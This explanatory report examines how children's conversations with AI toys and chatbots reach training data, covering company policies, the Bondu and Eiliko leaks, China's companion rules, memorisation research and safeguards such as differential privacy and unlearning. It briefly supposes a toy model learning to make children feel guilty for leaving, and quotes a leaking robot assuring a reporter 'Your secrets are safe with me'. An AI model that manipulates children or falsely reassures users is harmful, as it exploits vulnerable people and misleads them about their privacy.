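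Developers have a sound reason to want such records, because without recordings of children, toys will go on mishearing them. In Li's tests, an add-on trained on children's speech considerably reduced a speech recogniser's mistakes with young children. But the child whose voice improves the software takes the privacy risk, while the company and other children get most of the benefit, so it matters who agreed to the use of the recordings.

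The evidence that children's words reach training sets is much stronger for some routes than for others.

| Route | Who decides | What can stop it | Evidence for children's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research recordings | Researchers and parents | Parents' refusal, or a licence that bars the use | Documented |
| Device maker's own models | Device maker | Deletion of the records, or a promise not to train | Alleged in a US case about Alexa; broad terms leave room for it elsewhere |
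| Human review and labelling | Device maker or AI company | Limits on who can see or hear the records | Permitted by some chatbot terms |
| AI company, through a consumer chat account | AI company, unless the user opts out | The opt-out setting, or an exclusion for minors | Permitted by some terms in 2025 for teenagers |
| Model supplier, through a business account | Toy maker | The supplier's default exclusion | Possible if the toy maker opts in |
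| Sale of the data or the company | Seller and buyer | Deletion before the sale, a contract or the law | Possible |
| Leak | Whoever copies the data, then a developer who collects it | Better security, or filtering by the developer | Possible |

### The device maker's own models

A toy maker that holds the records and runs its own models can train those models on the records without asking any other company. A company that deletes the audio once it has the text, as Curio, Bondu and Miko promise to do, cannot use old recordings to train a speech recogniser or a voice classifier. But the transcripts are kept longer, and a developer can fine-tune a language model on transcripts alone. A maker with a 90-day limit could do this on day 80 and still meet its deadline by deleting the transcripts on day 90.

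In a privacy policy, the word "improve" can cover training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, but a notice inside its Nova chatbot told users that the company might review and keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Miko and Meta give vaguer reasons for collecting or keeping data, such as improving the user's experience or their products. A parent cannot tell whether this means counting the questions a robot failed to answer or training a new model on them.

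In the best-known allegation against a device maker, the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to improve the assistant (see the section on United States law). What outsiders know about Curio, Bondu and Miko comes mostly from the companies' policies and from security failures, neither of which would show that a company had trained a model on children's conversations. Policies are also a poor guide to what developers of large models have done. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish information about their training data, but King and colleagues expected little from it because the summaries need only be high-level and the law is hard to enforce.

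### People who listen and label

Before a recording can be used to train a model to recognise an emotion, someone has to listen to it and label it. In the invented example, a careful annotator would hear the word "scared" and correct the label, but she would also hear the girl's parents in the background. This review produces better training data and catches dangerous replies, but it requires a stranger to listen to a child in bed.

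According to King and colleagues, Google and OpenAI both described using people to review chats for model training, and both warned users not to enter personal information they would not want others to see. Google's warning covered "any data you would not want a reviewer to see". A six-year-old who thinks she is talking to a friend cannot follow that advice, though an adult can at least some of the time.

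Reviewed conversations can also be kept longer than others. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but if a person had reviewed a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Disconnecting a chat protects the user if a reviewer's copy leaks, but a parent who clears the account's history probably does not delete that copy.

Removing an account name does little if the conversation itself identifies the speaker. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Of the six companies that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training.

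A small company may have no separate review team. In a letter to Bondu, Senator Hassan quoted a statement that the "whole team" shared customer support work, "so they all had access". Reading a transcript to help a customer is not training, but if all staff have access to children's conversations, no internal barrier would stop one of them from copying the conversations into a training set.

### Business accounts and consumer chat accounts

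Most of the evidence about AI companies' terms concerns chatbots that people use directly. King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including privacy policies and help pages. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. Nearly all the documents date from May 2025, though they took account of a later change at Anthropic.

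The paper concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, this conclusion is based on the notice in Nova, though the paper's comparison marks Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". The companies differed more in how they treated children.

| Company and chatbot | Training on chats by default | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently, from the notice in the chatbot | The paper's text and its comparison disagree on whether teenagers could have accounts |
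| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after a change announced in August 2025 | Not accepted, but no age check when opening an account |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Trained on chats from ages 13 to 18 only if they opted in; opened Gemini to under-13s in May 2025 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Accepted from 13; no stated policy on training |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Accepted, but no training on signed-in users under 18 |
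| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Accepted from 13; no stated policy on training |

King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. The claim is well supported only for Google, which said it would train on the chats of teenagers who opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably treat teenagers like adults, because the companies accept teenagers and describe no special treatment for them. That is a fair reading of vague policies, but it is still an inference. It also applies to teenagers, while most toy owners are younger.

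These terms date from 2025 and may no longer apply. Before the paper appeared, Anthropic had already announced a change from training only on the chats of users who opted in to training on chats unless users opted out. It kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. A family therefore has to check the current terms of the service it uses, and check them again later.

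The default training setting matters because many people never change it. Suppose 10,000 families use a chatbot and 5% of them change the setting. The company can use the chats of 9,500 families for training if the setting is on by default, but only those of 500 if it is off, even though every family has a choice in both cases.

King and colleagues found that companies typically excluded their business customers' data from training by default. OpenAI stated that "organizations are opted out of data-sharing by default" unless they opted in. A toy maker that buys access to a language model, as Kumma's maker did from OpenAI, is normally a business customer. Under the 2025 terms, a child's sentence could become training data if she said it to ChatGPT on the family tablet, but not if she said it to a toy that used an OpenAI model through a business account.

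That protection depends on the toy maker. If it opted in, perhaps in return for a discount, its decision would cover every child who owned the toy, and parents would have no setting to reverse it. A maker that runs a model on its own servers, as Bondu says it does, avoids this choice, but then only its own policy limits training. Curio says its outside AI service deletes the data after each conversation. If so, the service would have nothing left to train on afterwards.

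AI suppliers' rules about children mostly cover safety and content rather than the use of conversations for training. When PIRG asked OpenAI how other companies were using its models in products for children, OpenAI pointed to usage policies that require those companies to "keep minors safe" and to avoid exposing them to unsuitable content, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. A toy's replies could comply with these rules even if its maker used every conversation to train AI.

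### Children on adults' accounts and in other people's homes

An exclusion for minors works only if the company knows the user is a minor. Microsoft's exclusion applied to signed-in users under 18, so a seven-year-old talking to Copilot on her father's account would have counted as an adult. Anthropic did not accept children as users, but it did not check ages when people opened accounts. With either company, the father's training setting, which he may have chosen with his own work emails in mind, would have determined whether his daughter's words could be used for training.

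A smart speaker in the kitchen raises the same problem even when nobody borrows a device. It picks up whoever speaks, and unless the family has set up a child's profile or the software recognises the child's voice, the company has no reason to handle a child's requests differently from an adult's. Software could estimate from the voice whether someone is a child and leave those recordings out of training. But it would have to analyse every voice in the house, and it would mistake some adults for children and some children for adults. Recordings of the children it mistook for adults would go into the training set.

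Visitors have no setting to control what a toy records. The *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, warns that a toy can record other children who play with it without their parents' consent. It can also overhear private family conversations. The parents of the child who owns the toy can delete their own account, but a visiting friend's parents may not know that a recording exists.

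The most effective protection is for a company to exclude by default any conversation that seems to involve a child, using clues that include its content, such as a request for a bedtime story. This would also exclude some useful adult data. The loss would be small for a company with millions of adult users and larger for a toy maker, whose users are nearly all children.

### Research recordings

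Training on children's recordings is best documented in research. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained models on recordings of children, as did Feng and colleagues. This work is open about its data and usually has the parents' consent, so it is also one of the easiest uses of children's recordings to defend.

Even when parents consent to research, the recordings can stay in use for longer than anyone expected. The children who were recorded commanding the robot dog Aibo are now adults. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues were still training speech models on their voices in 2024, and Tsangko and colleagues used the recordings in 2026 to test audio-language models, which did not exist when the children took part. A parent who agreed to the experiment could not have judged these uses. These uses seem harmless, but the same recordings could help a company build a commercial emotion detector.

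Whether a company may do that depends on the licence. Researchers often share recordings for non-commercial use only, which bars a toy maker from copying them into its own training set. The rules are less clear when researchers release a trained model instead of the recordings. BabyHuBERT and wav2vec-LB, two of the encoders in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, had already been trained on children's audio. A toy maker that built its product on such an encoder would benefit from the recordings without having copies of them. Researchers can close this gap by applying the limits on the recordings to any model they train on them, and by telling parents at the start whether companies may use the results.

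### Selling the data or the company

King and colleagues found that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI said they license training data from third parties, and that Google reportedly licensed posts from Reddit. A toy maker short of money might be able to sell a licence to its archive, since millions of conversations with young children would be hard to find elsewhere. This is an inference from the existence of a market for training data, and none of those companies said it had bought children's conversations.

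A transfer within one corporate group is even easier because it requires no sale. Meta's 2024 policy included the sentence "We also share information with Meta Companies to support innovation", with examples about training products to recognise objects and activities in videos. Microsoft said it used data from its Bing search engine, MSN and Copilot for AI training. If a large technology company bought a toy maker, wording this broad could let it move children's conversations into a general pool of training data.

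If the toy maker in the invented example failed, its database might be the most valuable thing it had left. A buyer could want the database to keep the toys working, or only for the conversations in it. The family's agreement was with the original company, but the terms may have allowed it to pass records to a successor. The surest protection would be to delete the conversations before the sale, but the company's creditors would have a reason to object. Regulators can impose conditions on such a sale if they learn of it in time.

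A buyer would get more than conversations. Amir (2026) reported in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* that the phone apps that accompany AI toys track users and collect personal data. Names, locations or device identifiers from an app could link a transcript back to a particular family, even if the company had removed personal details from the transcript.

### Leaks

In January 2026, two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that they could read children's conversations with Bondu's stuffed dinosaur because Bondu had left a web console for managing the product open to anyone who logged in with a Google account. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that more than 50,000 chat logs were exposed. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) adds that they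 came from virtually every child who had used the toy.

The console also showed the children's full names and birthdays, the pet names they had given their toys, their favourite snacks and the "objectives" that parents had set for their development, according to PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them*. Bondu closed the console quickly after the researchers reported it, and said that it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone else. Its rule of keeping every transcript until a year after the customer leaves made the exposure worse, because one mistake could reveal far more than if the company deleted transcripts after a week.

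An exposure in the autumn was much larger. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge into a small companion robot called Eiliko. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations, about 190 for each robot, and more than 31,000 profiles of children. Software had analysed the conversations to produce profiles with names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits. One adult's profile included the remark that she "has difficulty trusting family members". Azdoufal could also search the conversations, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death.

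A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. When the reporter asked whether the robot shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal could also rewrite the robot's memory remotely, and made it insist that the Earth was flat.

The exposure that Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal reported at Miko was different because the open files contained only the robot's side of each conversation. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) notes that these files often included children's names and details of what they had said. They were recordings of a synthetic voice, so nobody could have used them to train software on how children sound.

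None of these cases is evidence of training, because an exposure means only that an outsider could read the records, not that a developer used them to change a model. Either can happen without the other. The exposures do show that the raw material exists. Bondu had full transcripts, and Energize Lab had transcripts and inferred personality traits in a form that a developer could easily turn into a dataset. If Bondu's 50,000 chats averaged 300 words, they would contain 15 million words. That is a negligible addition to the text used to train a large language model, but plenty for fine-tuning one to talk like a toy.

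Leaked conversations would reach another company's model only if somebody copied them to a place where a developer collects data and the developer's filters missed them. Bondu's console required a login, so the automated programs that gather web pages for AI training would probably not have reached it. Eiliko's service was more exposed to these programs because it kept some photographs of children and short audio recordings at public web addresses. King and colleagues note that web collections may already contain personal data from earlier breaches. OpenAI said that it trained only on internet data that was "freely and openly accessible", which would also describe an unprotected database of children's recordings.

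Conversations can also reach the public web without a security failure. OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had chosen to share, and stopped after public criticism. Amazon has let search engines index shared Nova chats, after removing the user's name. A parent who shares a link to her child's exchange with a chatbot may therefore make it available to any company that collects web pages, including those whose chatbots her family has never used.

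### China's rules on training with users' conversations

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Under Article 16, a provider may not train a model on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it. Separate consent means that the user agrees specifically to this use, rather than just accepting the general terms.

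The Chinese internet regulator published a stricter first draft in December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains a translation of it, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the full final text in Japanese.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
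| Passing data to third parties | Explicit consent, plus a guardian's separate consent for data collected in "minor mode" | Explicit consent, with no extra rule for minor mode |
| Deleting past conversations | Users can delete, and guardians can request deletion for minors | Users can copy and delete, with no separate right for guardians |

According to Geopolitechs, the industry disliked the draft because nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China trained on users' data by default and let them opt out, and requiring separate consent would have made such data almost impossible to obtain. The final wording drops that requirement for ordinary adult conversation, such as a chat about films, but a chat about an illness probably still needs separate consent.

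The change may make little difference for young children. China's general privacy law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's separate consent to process it, so a six-year-old's conversation would fall under the training rule whatever she talked about. The companion rules also require a parent's consent before a provider offers the service to a child under 14 or processes the child's personal information. A 15-year-old has less protection, because the training rule covers only the sensitive parts of the conversation. A company might still argue that a transcript without names is no longer personal information, but that would be a weak argument for the girl's sentence about her parents.

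*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, concludes that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. It also uses children's companion toys as its typical example of physical products with emotional interaction, which suggests that chatbot toys fall within the rules. However, the rules exclude learning and education services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so a maker could argue that its toy is a language tutor. A tutor that remembers the child and comforts her at bedtime would be hard to fit into that exception.

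The rules limit training, but they also require providers to monitor a child's emotional state and keep some records, even if they may not train on those records. Providers must notice when a user shows extreme emotion and respond with calming content, contact a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is in danger, and keep logs as the law requires. The rules also require measures against tampering with training data, which is a risk for a company whose robots outsiders could reprogram as easily as Eiliko's.

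Regulators get more information than parents do. A provider must assess a service's safety before launching it and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the company handles its training data, and the report goes to the provincial internet regulator. If the company reports honestly, this could reveal a training practice that no privacy policy mentions.

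Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the penalties that apply where no other law provides one. The first are warnings and orders to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose case is serious, can be suspended from offering the service and fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if people come to harm, though suspension would matter far more to a large company.

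The rules cover services to the public within China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to reach providers based abroad. They would also do little for foreign children whose conversations end up in China. Eiliko can store conversations on Chinese servers, and the United States accounted for the largest share of the data that Azdoufal could read. The training rule would probably not cover an American child's words on a Chinese server, because the service she used was not offered to the public in China.

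## What a trained model keeps, and what prevents or undoes it

Training on a child's conversation slightly changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than storing the conversation as a file. Most of what the model learns from a conversation is general, such as how six-year-olds ask for a story. Sometimes, however, it memorises a particular sentence, meaning that it can later reproduce the sentence or that its behaviour reveals the sentence was in the training set.

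### How researchers measure memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a common definition of extractable text. A passage is extractable if the model's most likely continuation of the words before it in the training data is the passage itself, word for word. For example, if the training data contained "Night night Pickle, love from Ottilie Marsh" and the model completed "Night night Pickle, love from" with "Ottilie Marsh", the name would be extractable.

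Carlini and colleagues tested models that are small by today's standards. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. In a sample weighted towards passages that appeared many times, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. They extracted 33% of the sample from the largest model with 50 tokens of preceding text as the prompt and 65% with 450 tokens, so a test that uses short prompts can miss text that longer prompts would extract.

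Researchers also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data, such as a four-digit code next to an invented name. After training, they check how highly the model ranks the true code among all possible codes, and convert the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Here N is the number of possible codes and r is the rank of the true one. With 10,000 codes, exposure is about 13.3 if the model ranks the true code first and 1 if it ranks it in the middle of the list. The score can detect traces of the code that are too weak for the model ever to output it.

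Membership inference tests only whether a particular text or recording was in the training set. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random example from outside the training set. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

### Repetition, rarity and size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text that included invented biographies, some repeated up to 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens of training text, a model with eight billion parameters could nearly always supply a missing personal detail if given the rest of the biography. It did much worse if given only the person's name.

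The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens, so the risk depends on how much of the training data a passage makes up. This makes the risk greater with toy makers than with large AI companies. One child's conversations would be a tiny part of the trillions of words a large company trains on, but a toy maker that fine-tunes an existing model may use little except children's conversations. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership tests are much more effective on fine-tuned models than on models that have had only their initial training.

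Larger models also memorise passages after fewer repeats. In *Hubble*, the models with eight billion parameters memorised more than those with one billion at every level of repetition.

The effect of timing is less predictable. When Wei and colleagues added the repeated passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a similar pattern in a small model, where moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of fine-tuning to the last fifth raised its median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. With a larger model and a training schedule that made progressively smaller adjustments, the pattern reversed, and the late canaries left the weakest trace. A developer therefore cannot rely on putting children's data first to protect them.

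Rare details are vulnerable for a different reason. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) defined unintended memorisation as a model revealing training data that is unlike the rest and irrelevant to its task. A model can complete "Once upon a" because it has seen the phrase in thousands of stories, but to produce a pet's unusual name in the right place it must have retained the name itself.

Repetition alone is a poor guide to which personal details a model leaks. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on German hospital records and compared how often each name appeared with how often they could extract it. The number of appearances explained less than 24% of the variation in extraction. They suggest that the surrounding text and the usefulness of a name to the task matter more.

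### Memorisation in speech models

It is hard to test whether a speech recogniser has memorised its training data, because a good one transcribes a sentence correctly whether or not it was trained on it. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, avoided this problem by using synthetic recordings of random words at four times normal speed, which a recogniser could transcribe only if it had trained on them. When a recording was repeated 16 times in the training data, the larger of their two models nearly always reached the maximum score for exposure, a measure of memorisation. Children don't talk that fast, but a toddler's pronunciation can also be very different from the speech a recogniser usually encounters, so the result may apply to some children's speech.

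For audio-language models, recent evidence is more reassuring. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two models whose makers had published their training data. On a popular collection of audiobook recordings, the membership test had an AUC of 0.94 for one model. But a simple classifier with no access to the model scored 0.998 using only the sound of the recordings. The training and test recordings sounded different, so the high score was not good evidence of memorisation. On collections without such differences, the tests did about as well as guessing.

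Dong and colleagues did find a weak signal in recordings of European Parliament speeches, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models. The signal disappeared when they replaced each speaker's voice with a synthetic voice saying the same words. They conclude that the models retain a link between a speaker's voice and words, rather than either one separately. Part of this signal may again come from differences between the recordings, because the simple classifier scored 0.67 on them.

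Models that generate speech appear to be much more exposed. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three text-to-speech models and tried to identify the speakers in the training data. The AUC was above 0.80 in every setting and close to 1 in the strongest. For identifying individual recordings, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.90, but this test assumed access to the exact recording and its transcript. A company would create this risk if it used children's recordings to give its toys a childlike voice, but not if a toy only repeated the girl's words in a standard synthetic voice.

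Parents would struggle to find out whether a company had used their child's recording. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied a realistic case in which the owner has the recording but doesn't know what questions or captions the developer paired with it. They fine-tuned three audio-language models on some of 1,285 YouTube recordings and tried to identify which ones. Existing methods did little better than guessing, and their new method reached an AUC of only 0.60. It also needed the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which a talking toy doesn't display.

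### How exposed a child's talk is

Ordinary children's talk is hard to recognise in a model's output. A language model could write "Mummy and Daddy shout and I'm scared" without having trained on the girl's conversation, because the sentence uses common words in a common order. Her sentences are also short, and the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) finds that longer sequences are more likely to be memorised.

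The details around the sentence are more distinctive, because children often invent names for their toys and some children have unusual names themselves. If Ottilie Marsh tells her toy about Pickle and her parents' arguments on many evenings, the model may link the arguments with a combination of names that occurs nowhere else.

A child may say goodnight to the same toys in nearly the same words for months, and small changes in the wording offer little protection. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies of a 100-token passage into the books on which they fine-tuned a model. A test of whether the passage was in the training data had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were identical, 0.87 when four tokens were changed in every copy but one, and 0.59 when the passage appeared only once. Many developers remove exact duplicates of 50 tokens or more, but this would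 miss a bedtime phrase, which is usually shorter and varies from night to night.

Even a chat without personal details can help identify the speaker. Wei and colleagues added conversations under random usernames to their models' training data, then gave the models a description of one speaker's interests and background and had them pick that speaker's username out of ten. When chats had appeared 64 times in the training data, the best model was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack is weak and needs a lot of repetition, and the models could not reliably pick the right description for a username.

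### Harm without reproduction

A model can harm a child without revealing anything she said, because her presence in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a company trained a model only on children in treatment for anxiety, evidence that a girl's voice was in the training set would disclose her diagnosis.

Group-level profiling affects children who were never in the training data. A company could use thousands of conversations to learn which remarks tend to come from children whose parents are separating, then apply the pattern to a new customer's child. Even if her parents refused to let the company train on her conversations, it could still use what it learned from other families to make guesses about her. The guesses would often be wrong, for the same reasons emotion labels are, but the company could act on them anyway.

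Training can also make a toy more persuasive. If a maker fine-tuned its model on the longest conversations, the model would learn whatever had kept those children talking, including replies that made them feel guilty about leaving. This is a reasoned concern, not a documented practice among toy makers. Safeguards against memorisation would not prevent the harm, because it comes from a general pattern the developer wanted the model to learn, not from reproduced training data.

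### Safeguards before training

On-device processing is the strongest protection for the raw conversation, because the company cannot train on words it never receives. But it protects only the records that stay on the device. If the software processes a child's speech locally and then uploads a transcript for "product improvement", the transcript can enter a training set.

Immediate deletion gives similar protection if the company deletes the audio, the transcript and everything derived from them before anyone copies them. If the company trains on the conversation first, deletion gives no protection, because the girl's words have already changed the model.

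Removing names helps less than it seems to, and doing it carelessly can make memorisation worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters on bank customers' questions and added canaries with invented names and codes. They trained the model to produce only the reply, so when the code appeared in both the question and the reply, the model could copy it instead of memorising it. After 64 appearances, the median exposure was still below 1.2 when the researchers tested the model with the code hidden. When they removed the code from the question but left it in the reply, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 after 16 appearances.

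For a toy, this means a developer should check the toy's side of the conversation as carefully as the child's. If a filter removes "Ottilie" from the prompt but misses "Goodnight, Ottilie" in the reply, the model has to learn the name from the rest of the conversation. Leaving the name in both might produce less memorisation, though it would be a poor way to treat a child's data. The result applies only when the developer trains the model on the replies alone.

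Names can also leak when they appear only in the input. Szep and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the text before a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. It produced the correct name 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. The correct answers included only 15 different names in each case, so many were probably guesses at common names.

Dong and colleagues found a link between voice and words. They recommend addressing it by disguising voices or replacing them with synthetic speech before training, which would leave the words unchanged. Their experiment supports this indirectly, because it changed the voices only when testing models that had already trained on the originals. Meta makes a milder change, altering the pitch of recordings before staff listen to them, which protects the speaker from the listener but not from the model. Replacing the voice also removes much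 of what a developer wants from children's recordings, since a recogniser cannot learn how six-year-olds sound from an adult synthetic voice.

Filtering minors out of training data works only as well as the age estimates behind it. Suppose a company holds 100,000 recordings from family smart speakers, 10,000 of them of children. An age estimator that recognises 90% of the children's recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the adults' would remove 9,000 children's recordings and 4,500 adults', leaving 1,000 children's recordings in the training set. The children it missed would probably be those who sound most like adults, so teenagers would get the least protection. The maker of a chatbot toy could skip the age estimate and exclude all recordings from training.

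With federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to the company, which averages the changes from many devices. The recordings stay in the home. However, Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had shown these updates can reveal a speaker's identity. The averaged model can also memorise what a child said, as a centrally trained model can. Federated learning therefore protects more against a leak of stored recordings than against a model that reveals its training data, unless the company also limits how much each update can contribute.

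### Differential privacy and the child as the unit

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can change the result of training. The unit might be a sentence, a recording or everything from one person. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

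Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give more protection. Suppose ε is 2, δ is negligible, and a model trained without a girl's sentence would have a 1% chance of producing some revealing output. Adding her sentence to the training data could multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, raising it to 7.4%. This limit holds for every possible test, including ones not yet invented, so it is a much stronger guarantee than evidence that today's extraction tests fail.

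Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model trains. For each example, the software calculates the gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment based on that example. It clips the gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total before adjusting the model. Clipping without noise gives no mathematical guarantee, but it can be effective. In the speech recogniser tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced exposure from near the maximum to about 1. The larger model's word error rate rose only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but training took about twice as long.

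Google's VaultGemma is a billion-parameter language model with a full guarantee of differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε is at most 2 and δ at most 0.00000000011 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tried to extract about a million samples of the training text and detected no memorisation. The privacy protection made the model less capable. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while an ordinary Google model of the same size answered 40%. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the extraction test was likely to miss the sequences most at risk of memorisation.

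One reason is that the guarantee covers a single sequence. If the same text appears in two sequences, VaultGemma's accounting treats them as separate units, and the same applies to different conversations with one child. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) gives a formula for converting a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for k records. The new values are

ε for k records = k × ε

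δ for k records = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose a toy maker matched VaultGemma's guarantee. The formula gives these limits for a single child:

| Sequences from the child | Bound on ε | Bound on δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | Above 1 |
| 200 | 400 | Above 1 |

With 200 sequences, the revealing output could become up to e^400 times as likely, a factor of about 5 followed by 173 zeros. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit gives no protection. The guarantee already stops protecting her at 13 sequences, where δ reaches 1 or more and any outcome is permitted. That is roughly 10,000 words, which a talkative child and her toy could exchange in a few weeks.

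These are worst-case limits, not measurements of what the model would leak. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) describes general conversions of this kind as loose, so a more careful analysis might give a value much lower than 400. But a family needs a limit that the company can prove, and knowing only that the value is below 400 is not useful.

The solution is to make the child the unit, so that D and D′ differ by everything one child has said. The simplest method is to keep only one randomly chosen sequence from each child, which would discard 199 of the 200 in this example. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) also tests a method that can use several records from each user while limiting that user's total influence during training. Federated learning suits this approach because each toy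 sends one combined update, which the company can clip as a whole.

Small companies would find any of these methods difficult. The noise matters less when it is averaged over many examples, and VaultGemma's developers used batches of about 518,000 sequences. The 50,000 chats that Bondu exposed would fill only about a tenth of one batch. A toy maker would have to accept a much less useful model or a weaker privacy guarantee, or rely less on training.

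Even a strong differential privacy guarantee for a girl would not cover what her brother told his own toy about her, since those words belong to his data. It also would not prevent group-level profiling, because differential privacy is designed to let developers learn general patterns while hiding individuals.

### Removing a child's data after training

The most reliable way to remove a child's influence from a model is to retrain it without her data. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models, but retraining may be practical for a toy maker that only fine-tunes an existing model. Shilov and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 million tokens. At that rate, a collection the size of Bondu's archive might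 take about five hours. The company could retrain every month without the data of any child whose parents had asked for deletion.

To remove a child's training examples, a company must know which ones came from her. A company that disconnects reviewed chats from user accounts, as Google did, may be unable to find the examples a parent wants removed. It could find them if it kept a coded link between each child and her examples, stored apart from the conversations, but this would carry some risk to privacy.

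A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into groups of children and training a separate model on each group. Deleting one child's data then requires retraining only that group's model. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes earlier work that combined such models by averaging their parameters. Accuracy may fall because each model trains on less data.

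In approximate unlearning, the developer tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. The simplest method reverses the usual training by raising the loss on the child's examples, which makes the model less likely to produce them. Too much of this damages the model's other abilities, so most methods also train it on the data it should retain.

Szep and colleagues tested a more careful method that lowers the model's preference for specific names. It generally reduced leakage without much loss of performance, and it held up better than differential privacy when the testers sampled many answers. The method made the model less likely to reveal names in general. But the names used for unlearning were different from those the testers tried to extract, so the test did not show that a developer can remove a particular child's information on request.

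Removing a voice from a trained speech recogniser is harder. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) explains that recognisers process what someone says and who is speaking in closely entangled ways. No earlier method had removed a speaker's traces without making the recogniser worse at transcribing that speaker. With those methods, if a girl's parents asked for her voice to be deleted, her toy would understand her less well than before.

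Passing a test is weak evidence that unlearning has worked. An extraction test might fail to recover a child's data only because the prompt was too short, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low risk under one test does not establish low risk under another. A better check is to compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the child's data, but a developer who can retrain the model could use the retrained one instead.

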